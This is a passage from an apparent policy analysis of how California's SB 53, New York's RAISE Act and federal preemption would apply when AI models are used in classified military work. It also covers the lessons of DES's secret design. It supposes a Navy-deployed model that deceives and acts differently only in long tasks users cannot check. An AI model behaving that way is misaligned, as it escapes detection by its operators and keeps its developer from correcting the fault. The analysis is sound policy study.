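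The deceptive model would probably not trigger SB 53's duty to report serious incidents to the state. That duty covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and the Navy's operators are users, not its developer. SB 53 also excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a contract clause could override a state duty to publish.

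SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the model's deception created such a risk, the company could be penalized for falsely reassuring the public, even if it could lawfully stay silent. The law's whistleblower protections are narrower than those in Grassley's bill. They cover only employees whose work involves serious safety risks, and Sayidali and colleagues note that a danger must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, to qualify.

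New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 let developers withhold information controlled by federal law. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

Federal officials may weaken both laws. In December 2025, President Trump told agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI rules (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

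### How classified work can improve safety

Classified work can also make commercial models safer. For example, the NNSA's list of warning signs let Anthropic add a nuclear safeguard to a public product while the underlying information stayed classified.

Government contacts can also help a developer protect its weights. Foreign governments may know more about a company's weaknesses than the company does, and intelligence agencies can warn cleared staff about attack methods that have not been reported publicly. The threat is real enough that, according to Constantin, Anthropic told investors it expected more people to apply for jobs under false identities.

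The Navy example partly supports this view. If the model behaves differently only in long tasks that users cannot check, a military deployment might expose a fault that years of commercial testing missed. The public would then be no worse off than if the Navy had never used the model, but much worse off than if the Navy had let the company fix the fault.

DES shows both the benefit and the risk of secret advice. Its secret design rules protected bank customers from an attack that outsiders did not yet understand. But the NSA also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, and in 1998 the EFF built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days. Outside experts had been able to warn about the key length in the 1970s because it was public. They could not assess the design rules, and for years some wrongly suspected that the NSA had used them to plant a weakness.
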